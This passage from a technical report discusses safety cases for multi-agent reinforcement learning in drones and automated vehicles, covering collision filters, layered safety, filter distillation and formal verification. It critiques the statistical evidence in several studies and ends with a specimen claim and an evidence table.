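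Other guidance doesn't fully cover multi-agent systems either. The SACE guidance covers how one autonomous system interacts with others, but not the additional problems of several systems working together. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) lists safety questions for developers, including one about multi-agent training added after two experts reviewed the draft. Developers therefore have to write most of the multi-agent part of the argument themselves.

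### Collision filters

A safety case can also rely on safeguards outside the policy. A *collision filter* is a program that checks each action the policy proposes and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe one. Many filters use a *control barrier function* $h$, which is positive when there is room to spare and zero at the edge of safety. For two drones, $h$ could be the distance between them minus the smallest distance allowed. The filter permits only actions that satisfy

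$$\dot h + \alpha h \ge 0$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes. With $\alpha = 2$ per second and 50 cm to spare, the drones may approach each other at up to 1 metre per second. With 10 cm to spare, they may approach at only 0.2 metres per second. As long as a permitted action always exists, $h$ never falls below zero.

A filter applies its condition to every action the policy proposes, so it can protect a controller in situations the controller never met in training. But *LEARN* (2025), which describes a navigation method for small drones, notes that filters keep their guarantees only if they run often enough.

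There may also be no permitted action. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second needs 10 metres to stop. A filter that looks only one step ahead may let the car get within 6 metres of a parked van, when braking can no longer prevent a collision.

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) describes a filter that predicts, at every step, what would happen if all the vehicles braked to a standstill along their routes. The filter permits an action only if the vehicles would keep enough room throughout that stop, so braking is always available as a fallback. In tests based on recorded roundabout traffic, with 1,264 human-driven vehicles and 115 km of driving, the safeguarded policies had no collisions and shortened the median travel time by 14%.

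The guarantee assumes that the vehicles move exactly as the model predicts and start from a state in which they can still avoid a collision. It also assumes that every vehicle cooperates and shares its position and route over a reliable link with no delay. Developers can test the brakes and the radio separately from the policy, which is an advantage. But the guarantee doesn't cover ordinary drivers who don't broadcast their routes.

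### When three vehicles need incompatible actions

A filter that handles one pair of vehicles at a time can fail when three meet. Suppose drone 1 has drone 2 close ahead and drone 3 approaching fast from behind. Drone 1 must brake by at least 2 metres per second squared to stay clear of drone 2, and accelerate by at least 1 metre per second squared to stay clear of drone 3. It can meet either requirement alone, but it can't brake and accelerate at the same time.

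*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) describes three simulated air taxis that come too close even though every pair starts from a safe state and all three try to avoid a collision. Control engineers call such a starting point a *leaky corner*. Finding the safe states for every possible group would take far too much computation.

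Their method, *layered safety*, trains agents to stay out of these situations:

1. The researchers calculate a conflict range, the distance beyond which an agent can avoid another even if the other does the worst it can. For their small drones it is 1 metre, twice the required separation.
2. In training, an agent loses reward when two or more others are inside this range and approaching. A single neighbour brings no penalty, because the filter can deal with one.
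3. In operation, each agent identifies the neighbour it is most at risk of hitting and filters its action against that one.

A strict filter would keep agents from exploring early on, so the researchers leave it off for the first half of training. They also increase the required separation gradually from zero.

Choi and colleagues flew three small drones through two shared waypoints to separate landing spots. The drones finished in 12.95 seconds with layered safety and 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter. The second flight took longer because the filter kept one drone away from its crowded first waypoint, and the drone had to come back to it. The test therefore shows a gain in efficiency more than in safety.

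The researchers rebuilt this scenario in simulation, where the difference was much smaller. The policy with layered safety averaged 16.9 seconds, compared with 19.1 for a policy trained without safety measures. A policy trained with the filter but without the conflict penalty was faster still, at 16.1 seconds, but the penalty reduced how often several drones crowded together, from 11.8% to 10.8% of recorded moments.

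In another simulation, eight drones swapped places between two lines without ever breaking the separation limit, while drones using two alternative methods broke it about 9% of the time. Choi and colleagues describe this as a guarantee of complete safety, but 25 episodes without a violation are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 11%.

The air taxis sometimes came too close even with the filter. Compared with training without the filter, layered safety cut the share of recorded moments with too little separation from 0.055% to 0.021% where eight routes merged into one. Where two routes crossed, the share barely changed, at 0.058% and 0.056%, although the average trip was a third shorter. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical guarantee covers only pairs of aircraft, so a safety case that cites the filter still needs test results for larger groups.

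### Taking the filter away after training

A safety filter that plans for the whole team needs to know every agent's position and proposed action, and it takes longer to compute as the team grows. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) therefore uses the filter only in training.

Switching off a safety filter after training is dangerous. In one test, agents using a policy trained by a standard algorithm collided in 98% of episodes without the filter. During training, the filter had replaced unsafe actions with safe ones, and the algorithm had credited the good results to the unsafe actions. A clean record with a filter is therefore evidence about the policy and the filter together, and developers need to test the combination they will deploy.

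Gadipudi and colleagues' algorithm learns from the actions the agents actually carried out. It also trains the policy to copy the filter in thousands of artificial near-collisions, which agents rarely experience while the filter protects them. Without the filter, policies that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes.

Of the 1,800 episodes, a third had only one agent. The other 1,200 had three agents and give an upper limit of 0.25% on the failure rate. But they came from twelve separately trained policies with 100 episodes each, so the limit for any single policy is 3%. In 17 of 18 real flights with three or five drones, every drone reached its goal without contact, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 24%.

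The researchers also prove a limit on the chance of breaching a safety margin at each step:

$$\Pr(\text{collision at a given step}) \;\le\; \frac{C\;\mathbb{E}[\nu^2]}{(\alpha\rho)^2}$$

$\nu$ is the average amount by which the policy's action violates the filter's condition over the states sampled in training, and $\rho$ is now the safety margin in metres. $C$ is the largest factor by which any kind of state is more common in deployment than in the training sample. If unfamiliar partners push the agents into states that the sample never included, no finite $C$ exists and the limit gives no guarantee.

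The proof also assumes that robots can change their velocity instantly. The real drones used policies that control acceleration, so the researchers rely on tests for those policies.

### What formal verification guarantees

Formal verification proves that a model of the system has a stated property. The proof covers everything in the model, which no test can do. Hawkins and colleagues add that the model must resemble the real system and that the stated property must capture what the safety requirement means.

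The AMLAS-RL example shows how easily the property can be misstated. Imrie and colleagues use code 2 for hitting the obstacle and code 3 for reaching the goal, but their formal version of "reaches the goal in at least 60% of missions" refers to code 2. As printed, it requires the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so this is probably only a slip in the paper, but a proof of the printed property would have been misleading as safety evidence.

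*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints* (Riley, 2022) verifies plans before the agents learn. The engineer builds a simplified model of the site, with features such as its rooms, the routes between them and the risk in each. A program called a model checker then identifies joint plans that meet the safety requirements, and the agents learn only within a chosen plan. In one case study, the agents patrol a site while keeping their radiation exposure low.

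The guarantee covers the policies the agents learn, as long as the simplified model is accurate. Riley offers one extension for replacing an inaccurate model without losing everything the agents have learned, and another for handling changes in the environment. The hazards in the case studies are places, such as contaminated areas and unstable floors, rather than other agents whose behaviour is unknown.

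In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) verify policies after training. Their simulated drones look for three targets on a 20-by-20 grid and send each other short messages. For each drone, the researchers train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to copy the neural network that controls it. In teams of five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time.

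A model checker then examines the trees one pair of drones at a time, with the rest of the team represented only by statistics from 1,000 simulated episodes. Adding up the collision probabilities of all the pairs gives an upper limit on the team's collision probability. This limit was 0.3%, below the required maximum of 1%.

This result applies to the trees. The networks could behave differently at any of an episode's 200 steps, so the worst-case limit for them is

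$$0.003 + 200 \times 0.021 \approx 4.2$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so this limit gives no information, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. They therefore ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2%. If the episodes were independent, the 95% upper limit on the collision probability is about 0.3%. For these networks, the test is stronger evidence than the proof.

The statistics about the rest of the team add more uncertainty. Farooq and Iqbal estimate an error of up to 0.08 percentage points per pair. A team of seven has 21 pairs, so the total error could reach 1.68 points. That would exceed the 1% limit on its own, yet they write that the team stays well below it. The definition of a collision also covers only cases where two drones occupy the same cell. Drones come within two cells of each other in 2.8% of episodes, so a broader definition could push the collision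 rate above 1%.

Riley's method restricts what the agents can learn, and its guarantee depends on an accurate map of the hazards. Farooq and Iqbal do not restrict learning, and their guarantee depends on the copy, the team statistics and random starting positions. Both methods assume the developer knows the whole team in advance, so neither supports a claim about unfamiliar partners.

### A specimen claim

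Here is a claim that a racing team might make about a new drone controller:

*In three-lap races in this arena, with motion capture working and one to three opponents drawn equally from five listed kinds, this version of the controller touches another drone in fewer than 1% of races.*

Any contact counts, whoever caused it, and each race counts once. The policy that Geles and colleagues trained could not support this claim, because when four copies of it race each other, at least a tenth of the drones fail to finish.

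| Evidence | Finding that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|
| 299 real races without contact, with line-ups and starting positions drawn at random by an independent team | A single contact, unless the test plan allowed for one and set the total at 473 races |
| 3,000 simulated races against each kind of opponent, one of them held out of training | Contact in more than 1% of races with any one kind, if that kind could turn out to be common |
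| 30 real races rebuilt in the simulator | Drones passing closer together in reality than in the simulator |
| A search for failures with the listed opponents, using a computing budget set in advance | Repeatable contact from starting positions common enough to push the overall rate above 1% |
| Logs of the software version and the motion-capture signal | A change to the policy during the test, or races flown with a filter that the deployed drone lacks |

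Flying 299 races of about 16 seconds each takes less than an hour and a half, not counting battery changes. The list does not include an opponent trained to cause crashes, so a successful attack by one would not disprove the claim. It would still be a reason not to fly the drone where someone might want to make it crash.
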